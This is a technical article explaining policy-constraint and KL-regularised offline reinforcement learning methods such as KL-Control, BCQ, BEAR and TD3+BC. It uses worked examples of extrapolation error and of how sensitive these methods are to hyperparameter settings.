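# Policy-constraint and KL-regularised offline reinforcement learning, and its sensitivity to hyperparameters and tasks

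## Learning a policy from fixed data, and how it goes wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards how to make a sequence of decisions. Normally the agent acts in an environment such as a game or a robot simulator, observes what follows, and adjusts its behaviour over many trials. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call "batch" reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed dataset of experience that some other program or person produced. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medicine as an example. Nobody would let a half-trained program experiment on patients, but hospitals already hold records of treatments and their results.

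One family of offline methods keeps the learned policy close to the behaviour in the data, using either a hard limit or a penalty. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) tested a method with a penalty on nine Atari games. It often performed well at first and then failed. They concluded that it was not robust to its hyperparameters or to varied tasks, though they said more tuning might keep it stable. Whether tuning can do so depends on what causes the instability.

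### States, actions and values

At each step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment returns a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$. The record $(s, a, r, s')$ is called a transition, and an offline dataset is a collection of transitions. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The behaviour policy, $\pi_b$, is the rule or mixture of rules used to choose the actions in the dataset.

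The agent aims for a high return, which is the discounted sum of future rewards. A reward $k$ steps away has weight $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away has a weight of about 0.37. The Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy needs no further planning, since it can take the highest-valued action in every state.

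Q-learning estimates these values from transitions, one update at a time:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the old estimate toward the target, which is the bracketed quantity. Only the reward $r$ in the target comes from the data. The rest is the agent's estimate of what the next state is worth. Training one estimate on another is called bootstrapping, and it lets the agent learn from single transitions without waiting for an episode to end. The maximum runs over every action available in $s'$, including actions that never appear in the dataset.

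Atari games have far too many states for a table of values, so a neural network computes $Q$ instead. The best-known version is the deep Q-network, or DQN. Each adjustment to the network also shifts its own targets, so DQN computes them with a frozen copy, the target network, which is refreshed only occasionally (every 8,000 updates in the 2019 Atari comparison). This slows the movement of the targets but doesn't check them against what actually happens in the environment. In robotics, actions are continuous, so no program can list them all to find the one with the highest $Q$-value. Actor-critic methods instead train a second network, the actor, to output that action, and call the Q-function the critic.

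### Extrapolation error

In principle, Q-learning works with data from any policy, so the simplest offline method is to run it on a fixed dataset without collecting more data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed that this fails badly and named the cause extrapolation error.

If the dataset contains a state $s'$ but no example of action $a'$ in that state, no update trains $Q(s',a')$ directly. The network still outputs a value for it, which depends on the initial weights and on how the network generalises from other states and actions. Some of these untrained values will be too high and others too low. The maximum over actions selects the highest value, so overestimates enter the target for any recorded action that led to $s'$. This step is called a backup, and later backups carry the error to earlier states. Actions that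 are rare in the dataset cause a milder form of this problem, because training weights each action by its frequency in the data, and a network can fit the dataset well overall while its values for rare actions are far from correct.

In an example with two states, A and B, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the only action in A is *go*, which gives no reward and leads to B. In B, *left* gives a reward of 1 and *right* gives 0, and both end the episode. The true value of *go* is therefore $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. The dataset contains *go* and *left* many times but never *right*. Suppose the network outputs 5 for *right*. Training sets the value of *left* correctly to 1, but the target for *go* becomes $0 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, five times the true value. The learned policy chooses *right* and gets no reward, whereas the behaviour policy got 1 every time. If the arbitrary output had been −5 instead, the maximum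 in B would have been the correct value of 1, and the policy would have chosen *left*.

An online agent with the same bad estimate would soon correct it. The agent goes *right* because that looks best, and receives a reward of 0. With $\alpha = 0.5$, three attempts lower the estimate from 5 to 2.5, 1.25 and then 0.625, at which point *left* looks better. The value of *go* then drifts back to 0.9. Online, the agent tries actions it overestimates and so corrects the estimates, and Fujimoto, Meger and Precup point out that this can even be a useful form of exploration. The offline agent never gets to try *right*, and more passes over the same data don't help because none of the transitions contains that action.

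The error so far is large but stable. It can also grow, because a network's outputs share weights and a change to one moves others. Suppose that each unit of increase in the value of *go* also raises the value of *right* by 1.2, which we can call the spillover. Starting from zero, successive targets for *go* are then 4.5, 9.36 and 14.61. Each increase is 1.08 times the one before, so the targets grow without limit, although no episode can return more than 1. This is value divergence, where estimates drift, up or down, far beyond any possible return. With a spillover of 0.5, the estimate settles at about 8.2, which is still badly wrong. The boundary between settling and diverging is a spillover of $1/0.9$, or about 1.11, so the same dataset can give a stable error or a runaway one depending on how the network generalises.

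### The first demonstrations

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup trained a standard actor-critic method called DDPG on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, without letting it act during training. They tried three datasets:

- the complete experience of another DDPG agent over a million steps, with heavy random noise added to its actions so that the data would be varied;
- the experience of a second agent still in training, with both agents learning from the same stored data as it came in;
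- a million transitions from an already trained expert.

The offline agent did much worse than the agent that produced the data in all three cases. The shared-data case is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and data, and differed only in that one agent's choices shaped the data. A large gap still appeared in every trial. With expert data, the offline agent quickly moved to actions that the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged. The paper's remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, restricts the agent to actions that resemble those in the data.

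In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) extended the shared-data experiment from Hopper to 57 Atari games, using a variant of DQN. The passive agent again generally failed to learn from data that was good enough for its active counterpart. When the passive agent generated 10–20% of the data itself, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it closed. This is what one would expect if the passive agent fails because it cannot test its own mistakes.

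In another experiment, they gave the passive agent the active agent's targets, so that it no longer bootstrapped from its own errors. The over-estimation disappeared, but the agent still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. They concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but does not cause it. In the two-state example, too, the network still outputs 5 for *right* even with a correct target for *go*, and the policy still goes right. A method that only keeps the value estimates from exploding may therefore still produce a bad policy.

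Recent papers still give the same basic account. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes the same spread of error through backups, and *SMAC* (2026) adds that over-estimated values reinforce the policy's choice of bad actions from outside the data.

### Measuring distance from the data

Keeping a policy near the data requires some measure of "near". The most common one is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same actions,

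$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Because the average uses the probabilities in $p$, swapping the two distributions changes the answer. Suppose that in some state the behaviour policy goes left with probability 0.50, right with 0.49, and jumps with 0.01. Compare two learned policies:

| Learned policy | Left | Right | Jump | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_b)$ | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_b\,\Vert\,\pi)$ |
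|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always left | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| Jumps half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

The two directions rank the policies in opposite order. The divergence of the policy from the data, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)$, is large when the policy favours actions that the data hardly contain, and small when it only drops a common one. This suits an offline agent, which improves on the data by dropping the worse actions and runs into extrapolation error by adding new ones. The divergence of the data from the policy, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_b\,\|\,\pi)$, mostly penalises a policy that fails to reproduce what the data contain. Minimising it alone amounts to behaviour cloning, the supervised imitation of recorded actions without using reward. Neither direction accounts for the number of records. Both treat an action with probability 0.01 the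 same way whether the dataset contains it once or ten thousand times, though its value estimate is far more reliable in the second case.

### Atari and D4RL

Most of the evidence comes from two test beds. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned games for the Atari 2600 console into reinforcement learning problems. The agent sees the screen and chooses among 18 joystick actions, and the reward is usually the change in score. The console has no source of randomness, so an agent could succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. To prevent this, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) introduced "sticky actions", where the game has a fixed probability of repeating the agent's previous action instead of using the new one. For an offline experiment, researchers record the play of some agent, train a new agent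 on the recordings, and use the game itself only to score the new agent. The 2019 comparison clipped each reward to between −1 and 1 and set $\gamma = 0.99$. No true value can then exceed 100, so an estimate above 100 is a sign of divergence.

D4RL is a collection of offline datasets that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, released, and Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, still call it the default benchmark. Its most used part has three simulated robots, half-cheetah, hopper and walker2d, whose actions are continuous. The labels tell how the data came about. To make scores comparable across tasks, D4RL rescales them so that a policy of random actions gets 0 and an expert gets 100:

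$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}$$

The last two columns below give normalised scores on half-cheetah for behaviour cloning and soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC is an online method, which Fu and colleagues ran offline without constraining its policy to stay close to the data.

| Label | Source of the data | Transitions | Cloning | Offline SAC |
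|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | an untrained policy | 1,000,000 | 2.1 | 30.5 |
| medium | a partly trained policy | 1,000,000 | 36.1 | −4.3 |
| medium-replay | all experience up to the medium level | 101,000 | 38.4 | −2.4 |
| medium-expert | half expert, half weaker data | 2,000,000 | 35.8 | 1.8 |

Across the three robots, offline SAC beat cloning on the three purely random datasets but lost on the other nine, where it usually scored close to zero. This is roughly what we would expect from extrapolation error, since random behaviour covers a wide range of actions and leaves fewer gaps in the data. But a clone of random behaviour is very easy to beat, and SAC won by a large margin only on half-cheetah. SAC also lost on the medium-replay datasets, which are varied too, so variety alone was not enough.

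Scores from different dataset releases may not be comparable. D4RL depends on unmaintained simulator software. Younis and colleagues regenerated other parts of D4RL, but their locomotion datasets are new, with different labels (simple, medium, expert) and experts that are stronger by a factor of 1.34 on half-cheetah and 1.49 on walker2d. A score of 100 on the new datasets therefore means a higher return than in D4RL.

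### Why tuning needs trials

A hyperparameter is a setting fixed before training, unlike the network weights, which training adjusts. Examples are the learning rate, the discount factor and the interval between target network updates. A penalised method adds the regularisation strength, which sets how heavily it penalises the policy for moving away from the data. Tuning means training once with each candidate setting and keeping the setting that gives the best policy, so it requires a way to tell which policy is best.

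In supervised learning, a held-back part of the dataset does this job. Held-back transitions are much less useful here because they show only what followed the recorded actions, and a new policy is interesting where it acts differently. The agent's own Q-values are no substitute, since in the two-state example they estimate a return of 4.5 for a policy that earns nothing. Statistical methods can estimate a policy's return from another policy's data, but in 2020 Fu and colleagues judged them not yet reliable enough for a benchmark.

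Researchers therefore usually run the trained policy in the simulator. In the 2019 Atari comparison, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues scored each agent on ten episodes after every 50,000 of its 10 million training steps, or 2,000 episodes per training run on each game. A hospital could not test policies this way, and Fu and colleagues warn that results tuned in a simulator make methods look more promising for truly offline use than they are. Choosing the best checkpoint after training has the same effect, and Younis and colleagues call their own best-checkpoint scores optimistic for that reason.

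A partial solution is to tune hyperparameters on some tasks and report results on others. Bellemare and colleagues tuned on five Atari games and tested on 50 more, though in 2017 Machado and colleagues found that later work had followed this practice inconsistently. D4RL proposed a similar split that allows tuning on half-cheetah and walker2d and reserves hopper and a four-legged "ant" for the final test. Such a split gives a fair score, but it yields a good policy only if settings that suit the tuning tasks also suit the test tasks.

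## How penalties and constraints hold a policy near the data

KL-Control, the penalised method in the 2019 Atari comparison, began as a way to train chatbots. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) wanted to learn which replies people liked from recordings of them talking to more than 40 dialogue models. Each action was the next word, from a vocabulary of 20,000, so the recordings contained almost none of the possible actions in any given state. The researchers used a language model that already produced plausible sentences as a prior, meaning a reference distribution $p(a|s)$ over actions, and penalised the new policy for departing from it.

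### From a penalty to a policy

KL-control maximises the expected total reward divided by a constant $c$, minus the KL divergence of the policy from the prior:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{total reward}]}{c} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)$$

The divergence here compares whole sequences of actions. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the objective splits into one contribution per step:

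$$\frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \ln p(a|s) - \ln \pi(a|s)$$

The $\ln p$ term penalises actions that are unlikely under the prior. It is about −0.1 for an action with probability 0.90 and −4.6 for one with probability 0.01. The $-\ln \pi$ term, averaged over the policy's own choices, is the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. Jaques and colleagues wanted that variety because dialogue models tend to repeat the same few replies. The two terms cancel when the policy equals the prior.

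Multiplying the objective by $c$ turns it into reward minus $c$ times the divergence, without changing which policy is best. So $c$ is the regularisation strength, and a larger $c$ keeps the policy closer to the prior.

The best policy has a closed form. Take a single state with fixed value estimates $Q(a)$. The task is to maximise $\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a) - c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)$. Define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{p(a)\,e^{Q(a)/c}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a p(a)\,e^{Q(a)/c}$$

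Substituting these into the objective and rearranging gives $c \ln Z - c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence in the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the prior times the exponential of value divided by strength, and the state's value is $c \ln Z$.

This quantity is the soft value, or "log-sum-exp", and it replaces the maximum in Q-learning. It approaches the highest value among actions with nonzero probability under the prior as $c$ approaches zero, and the average value under the prior as $c$ grows. KL-control thus covers the range between Q-learning and evaluating the prior.

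### One state at three strengths

Consider a state with three actions, which the prior chooses with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Their estimated values are 1, 2 and 8, and the 8 is an overestimate.

| Strength $c$ | Common (value 1) | Uncommon (value 2) | Rare (value 8) | KL from prior | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2% | 91% | 3.86 | 3.49 |
| 2 | 65% | 11% | 24% | 0.57 | 1.64 |
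| 5 | 86% | 10% | 4% | 0.03 | 1.25 |

Doubling all the values at strength 2 gives the first row's probabilities again, with 91% on the rare action, because only the ratio of value to strength enters the formula. Changing the reward scale therefore changes how tightly a given coefficient holds the policy to the data. Adding a constant to every value has no effect, because the probabilities depend on the gaps between the actions' values. The Atari comparison clipped rewards, which limits the size of any single reward, but the gaps also depend on how often rewards come and how much one action matters. A fixed $c$ can therefore constrain the policy more tightly in some games than in others.

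Within a single training run, a fixed penalty also constrains the policy less as errors in the value estimates grow. If bootstrapping raises the rare action's estimate from 8 to 16 while the other two estimates stay the same, that action's share at penalty strength 2 rises from 24% to 95%.

If the rare action is really worth 0, the prior earns 1.08 on average, and the three policies in the table earn 0.11, 0.87 and 1.07. No penalty strength does noticeably better than 1.08, although always taking the uncommon action would earn 2. Lowering $c$ enough to favour the uncommon action favours the rare one even more. This constructed case shows that there can be no good setting for a KL penalty, even in a single state.

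One way to avoid the scale problem is to limit the divergence instead of fixing the penalty strength. If the limit is 0.57, the best policy gives the rare action a probability of 24% at any reward scale, and doubling the rewards doubles the penalty strength needed to enforce the limit. The practitioner then tunes the limit, and the algorithm has to keep adjusting the penalty strength during training.

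### Psi-learning and the pessimistic target

Jaques and colleagues fold the prior into the function that the network learns. If $\Psi(s,a) = \ln p(a|s) + Q(s,a)/c$, then the soft value divided by $c$ is just the logarithm of the summed exponentials of $\Psi$, and the update target becomes

$$\Psi(s,a) \leftarrow \frac{r}{c} + \ln p(a|s) + \gamma \ln \sum_{a'} e^{\Psi(s',a')}$$

In Ψ-learning, the policy picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{\Psi(s,a)}$. The method still bootstraps from a sum over every action, including those missing from the dataset, but the prior gives those actions less weight.

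In the earlier two-state example, the network gave the unrecorded action *right* a value of 5, and Q-learning set the target for *go* to 4.5 when the true value was 0.9. Suppose the prior gives *right* a probability of 0.001. At strength $c = 1$, the soft value of state B is 1.05 and the target for *go* is 0.95, close to the true value. But if the network had output 12 for *right*, the target would be 4.6. The prior can offset an overestimate only up to a certain size, which depends on $c$.

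A second method makes the target pessimistic using dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units. Jaques and colleagues run the target network several times, each with a new random selection (a "mask"), and keep the lowest value. The outputs should vary most where the network has little data, so taking the minimum should lower those estimates most. This takes less compute than training several separate networks, which was the usual way to get a lower bound.

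For the Atari version, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues trained the prior by behaviour cloning on the dataset, whereas the chatbot prior was pre-trained separately. They also took the minimum after the log-sum-exp, while Jaques and colleagues define it as applying to each action's value first. Suppose one mask gives two actions the values 3 and 0, and another gives 0 and 3. The minimum for each action is 0, and the log-sum-exp of those minimums is 0.69. Taking the log-sum-exp first gives 3.05 for both masks, so the minimum is 3.05. The Atari version is therefore never more pessimistic than the chatbot version, and can be much less so.

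They also had the agent take the action with the highest $\Psi$ instead of choosing at random in proportion to $e^\Psi$, because this scored better. In the three-action state, this agent always takes the rare action when $c$ is below about 1.56 and the common one when it is above. A small change in $c$ or in the value estimates can therefore switch which action the agent always takes in a state.

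### Penalising the values or only the policy

KL-Control applies its penalty in the value targets as well as in the choice of action. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a framework called BRAC (behaviour regularised actor-critic) to separate these choices. Its actor maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] - \alpha D(\pi, \pi_b)$$

for any measure of distance $D$, where $\alpha$ is the regularisation strength. With a value penalty, the critic's target also subtracts the distance at the next state:

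$$r + \gamma\left(Q(s',a') - \alpha D(\pi, \pi_b)\right)$$

With policy regularisation alone, the critic's target leaves the distance out.

At strength 2, the policy in the three-action state has an average estimated value of 2.79. Policy regularisation passes all of this value back to earlier states. A value penalty first subtracts 1.14, twice the divergence of 0.57, and passes back 1.64. The value penalty therefore reduces how much of the overestimate spreads to earlier states, and it gives the agent a reason to avoid states where it would later have to depart from the data.

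The drawback is that penalties add up over an episode. A penalty of 1.14 at every step adds up to 114 at $\gamma = 0.99$, more than the highest possible return in the Atari comparison. Penalised values can therefore fall far below any real score even when nothing has diverged, and how far they fall depends on the length of the task as well as on $\alpha$.

BRAC also allows different measures of the distance between the learned policy and the behaviour policy. It can estimate the KL divergence from a cloned model of the behaviour policy, or from a second network trained to tell the learned policy's actions from the recorded ones. The alternatives are a kernel distance and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Wu and colleagues class KL-Control as a KL value penalty. Their experiments compare these variants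 and are part of the evidence on full hyperparameter sweeps.

### Removing actions from the choice

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) has no penalty. It narrows the set of actions that the agent may consider, then takes the one with the highest value. For games with a short list of actions, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues train a cloning network $G(a|s)$ and keep an action only if

$$\frac{G(a|s)}{\max_{\hat a} G(\hat a|s)} > \tau$$

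The agent applies the same rule when it acts and when it computes targets. At $\tau = 0$ the method is ordinary Q-learning, and at $\tau = 1$ it is imitation learning.

In the three-action state, the ratios are 1, 0.1 and 0.011. Any threshold from 0.011 up to 0.1 removes the rare action and keeps the uncommon one, so the agent earns 2. A threshold of 0.2 leaves only the common action. A threshold of 0.01 keeps all three actions, and the agent then takes the rare one every time. Unlike the KL penalty, the threshold has a range of good settings, but the agent's choice changes abruptly outside it. Scaling the rewards makes no difference, because BCQ uses only the order of the values.

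For continuous actions, the original version by Fujimoto, Meger and Precup trains a generative model to imitate the recorded actions. The agent samples $n$ actions from this model, lets a second network adjust each by at most $\Phi$, and takes the one with the highest estimated value. With $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$ this is close to cloning, and it approaches Q-learning as both grow. The training targets blend the estimates of two critics, with more weight on the lower one. The paper proves that the basic method converges to the best policy within the data in small deterministic environments, but this proof doesn't cover the neural network version.

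In the dialogue paper, Jaques and colleagues compared KL-control with yet another version of BCQ, which draws several words from the prior and takes the one with the highest value. With ten draws in the three-action state, this method picks the rare action 10% of the time, the uncommon one 56% and the common one 35%, for an average return of 1.46. That return is higher than any KL-penalised policy achieves in that state, but unlike a threshold, the method never fully excludes the rare action. Because the versions of BCQ differ in this way, a result for one need not hold for another.

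### A kernel distance with an adaptive weight

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) introduced BEAR, short for bootstrapping error accumulation reduction. BEAR is designed to forbid actions that the behaviour policy hardly ever takes and leave the agent free to choose among the rest. Computing that restriction exactly is impractical with continuous actions, so BEAR approximates it with a distance called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

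MMD needs only samples of actions, with no model of their probabilities. A function $k(x,y)$, the kernel, gives a score for how similar two actions are. If $x$ and $x'$ are actions from the policy, and $y$ and $y'$ come from the data,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]$$

BEAR requires the MMD to stay below a limit, which Kumar and colleagues set to 0.05. The weight on the MMD rises when the policy is over the limit and falls when it is under. This should make the constraint independent of the reward scale, but Wu and colleagues found that the weight kept rising at the recommended limit. This meant that the policy almost never met the constraint and BEAR was in effect running with a large penalty.

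MMD may not do what Kumar and colleagues wanted. Suppose half the recorded actions are left and half are right, and the kernel is 1 for identical actions and 0 otherwise. A policy that always goes left has a squared MMD of 0.5, and one that always takes an unrecorded third action has 1.5. The distance is larger for the policy that leaves the data, but it is also above zero for a policy that always chooses the better of two well-recorded actions. Kumar and colleagues argue that with few samples the measured MMD depends mostly on whether the actions overlap, and support this with simulations and with somewhat better results from 4 samples than from 10. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) objects that the justification is largely empirical, and reports numerical instability on some narrow datasets.

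### Squared error to the recorded action

TD3+BC is much simpler. It starts from TD3, an online actor-critic method that trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a cloning term to the actor's objective, which becomes the average over the dataset of

$$\lambda\,Q(s,\hat a) - \|\hat a - a\|^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\text{mean of } |Q|}$$

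Here $a$ is the recorded action, and $\hat a$ is the single action the actor outputs in state $s$. TD3+BC also rescales the state features to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents TD3+BC as a simple and strong baseline.

For actions between −1 and 1, the squared error is at most 4 in each dimension, while $Q$ can be any size. Dividing $Q$ by its mean size keeps the balance between the two terms unchanged if all rewards are doubled. It also helps if values inflate together during training, because the common factor cancels out.

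However, it does not correct for a constant added to every estimate. If the estimates in the three-action state were 101, 102 and 108 instead of 1, 2 and 8, their average under the prior would be 87 times larger, and $\lambda$ would be 87 times smaller. The cloning term would then dominate, even though the gaps between the estimates are the same.

Because $\alpha$ multiplies the value term, a larger $\alpha$ means less imitation, the opposite of BRAC's $\alpha$. Fujimoto and Gu set it to 2.5. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps this convention but adjusts $\alpha$ during training. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) puts $\alpha$ on the cloning term instead, so a large $\alpha$ copied from a paper with the other convention can strengthen imitation when it was meant to weaken it.

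A squared-error penalty pulls the policy toward the average recorded action, which is close to the data only when the recorded actions cluster around one point. If half the recorded actions are hard left (−1) and half are hard right (+1), the action with the smallest average squared error is 0, straight ahead, which never occurs in the data.

The cloning term can also keep the policy from the best action even when the value estimates are perfect. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this in a one-step task with two-dimensional actions. The best action is (0, 0), the recorded actions scatter around (2, 2), and the agent has the true value function $-\|a\|^2$. At $\lambda = 1$, the objective above is highest at (1, 1), halfway between the two points. Raising $\lambda$ moves the action closer to the optimum, but it never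 gets there. A KL penalty and a likelihood-based cloning term also left the policy short of the optimum, though the likelihood-based term came closest.

Fujimoto and Gu see no fundamental reason to prefer one divergence over another, but the choice affects how the method fails, as the left-or-right example shows.

### Imitation weighted by advantage

Another way to use the KL-control formula is to turn it into supervised learning. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, start from a limit on the KL divergence and arrive at the same kind of policy, the behaviour policy times $e^{A(s,a)/\beta}$. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better an action does than the behaviour policy's average in that state. They then train a network to match this policy by maximising

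$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[e^{A(s,a)/\beta}\,\ln \pi(a|s)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset. This is behaviour cloning in which better actions count for more. The actor trains only on recorded actions, so it needs neither a model of the behaviour policy nor values for actions outside the data. A larger $\beta$ brings the weights closer together and the policy closer to plain cloning. Although the derivation starts from a limit, Peng and colleagues found that a fixed $\beta$ works well enough, which means that the reward scale matters again.

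The weights can become very large. At $\beta = 1$ in the three-action state, a record of the rare action counts about 1,100 times as much as a record of the common one. Peng and colleagues therefore cap the weights. With a cap of 20, the rare action's share falls from 91% to 17%. The cap is thus a second constraint on the policy, and changing the reward scale changes how often it applies.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), a later method, also trains its policy by weighted cloning. But in the formula given in *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), $\beta$ multiplies the advantage, so a larger $\beta$ means less imitation. The same paper used an $\alpha$ of 0.2 for TD3+BC on its robot-hand tasks because that worked better than the official 2.5.

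| Method | Setting | Closer to the data when it is | Does doubling the rewards change the balance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-Control | $c$ | larger | yes |
| BRAC | $\alpha$ | larger | yes |
| BCQ, discrete | threshold $\tau$ | larger | no |
| BCQ, continuous | $n$ and $\Phi$ | smaller | no |
| BEAR | limit on MMD | smaller | no, if the weight can adapt |
| TD3+BC | $\alpha$ | smaller | no |
| Advantage-weighted regression | $\beta$ | larger | yes |
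| IQL | $\beta$ | smaller | yes |

### Matching the distribution or staying within its support

The support of the behaviour policy in a state is the set of actions to which it gives any probability. A support constraint requires only that the learned policy give no probability to other actions:

$$\pi_b(a|s) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(a|s) = 0$$

Distribution matching is stricter than a support constraint because it also requires the learned policy to choose the permitted actions about as often as the behaviour policy did. The difference is greatest when the data are nearly random. If the behaviour policy picks evenly among five actions, always taking the best one satisfies the support constraint but has a KL divergence of $\ln 5$, or about 1.61. Kumar and colleagues point out that a policy that must match near-uniform behaviour will also act almost randomly, even when the data are good enough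 to learn from.

*Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) treats both constraints as settings of one parameter, $k$. In this section's notation, the policy is proportional to $p(a|s)^k\,e^{Q(s,a)/c}$. At $k = 1$ this is KL-control. At $k = 0$ the prior only determines which actions are allowed, and at large $k$ the result is close to cloning.

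In the three-action state at $c = 2$, the rare action gets 93% of the probability at $k = 0$, 24% at $k = 1$ and 0.4% at $k = 2$. A pure support constraint therefore does worst here, because the rare action is in the data but not often enough for a reliable value. The version that Kumar and colleagues analyse avoids this by excluding every action whose probability is below a cut-off. The cut-off is one more setting to choose, like the threshold in BCQ, which has the same role. In practice some cut-off is hard to avoid, because a cloning network rarely outputs a probability of exactly zero.

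The best argument for support constraints concerns data that are varied in some states and uniform in others. In *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of driving, where nearly everyone stops at a red light but people merge onto a motorway in many different ways. They built a maze with narrow hallways, where the recorded behaviour mostly heads for the goal, and wide rooms, where it wanders. They trained agents with advantage-weighted regression and with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of actions that are more common under the policy than in the data. Both kinds of agent got stuck in the rooms, even after Singh and colleagues tuned the methods by running them in the maze. With weaker constraints, the agents hit the hallway walls instead.

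Sometimes no single penalty strength $c$ works in both a room and a hallway. Suppose five actions are equally common in the room's data, and one is better than the rest by $g$. For a KL-penalised policy to take that action 95% of the time, $c$ must be at most $g/4.33$. In the hallway's data, suppose 98% of actions are forward and each of the other four actions accounts for 0.5%. If the estimate for one of those four is too high and exceeds the others by $h$, keeping that action's probability below half requires $c$ to be above $h/5.29$. If $h$ exceeds about $1.22g$, no single $c$ meets both conditions.

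Singh and colleagues respond by reweighting the data separately in each state, so that the constraint no longer pulls the policy toward poor but common actions. Their method reached the goal in 80% of attempts. They report that the D4RL datasets are not uneven in this way, which may explain why distribution matching often does better than support constraints on them.

Other methods try to keep the policy within the data's support more directly. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a term that rewards the policy for keeping its total probability inside the support, without favouring particular actions there. Zhang, So and colleagues (2026), in *LASER*, argue that KL penalties can be too restrictive, while MMD and Wasserstein penalties can be too loose to keep out unrecorded actions. They train a decoder that turns random inputs into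 actions like those in the data, and let the policy choose only the decoder's input. If the decoder is accurate, every resulting action lies within the support.

This was not enough in their test, a simple navigation task with a wall between the agent and its target. The policy settled on a false peak in the value estimates and got stuck at the wall, although its actions stayed within the support. Adding an entropy bonus to the objective fixed this by making the policy try a wider range of permitted actions during training. For fixed value estimates, the best policy under that bonus is a uniform prior over the allowed inputs times $e^{Q/\alpha}$, which is the KL-control formula with a different prior.

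## What the theory guarantees, and under which assumptions

The cleanest guarantee for a policy constraint applies to problems small enough for a table with one value per state and action. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proved it for a tabular version of BCQ. The update is ordinary Q-learning, except that the maximum runs only over actions that the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ contains in the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'\,:\,(s',a')\in\mathcal{D}} Q(s',a')\right)$$

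In the two-state example, the maximum in B now covers only *left*, so the target for *go* is the correct 0.9, whatever value *right* has.

The theorem requires a deterministic environment and a coherent dataset. A dataset is coherent if it records at least one action from every state its transitions lead to, except states where the episode ends. Complete episodes always satisfy this, but a random sample of single transitions may not. If training also keeps revisiting every transition while the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, the values converge to those of the best policy that takes only actions recorded in the dataset for each state. That policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from every state in the dataset. The data need not be varied, though with a single recorded episode the best such policy may just repeat it.

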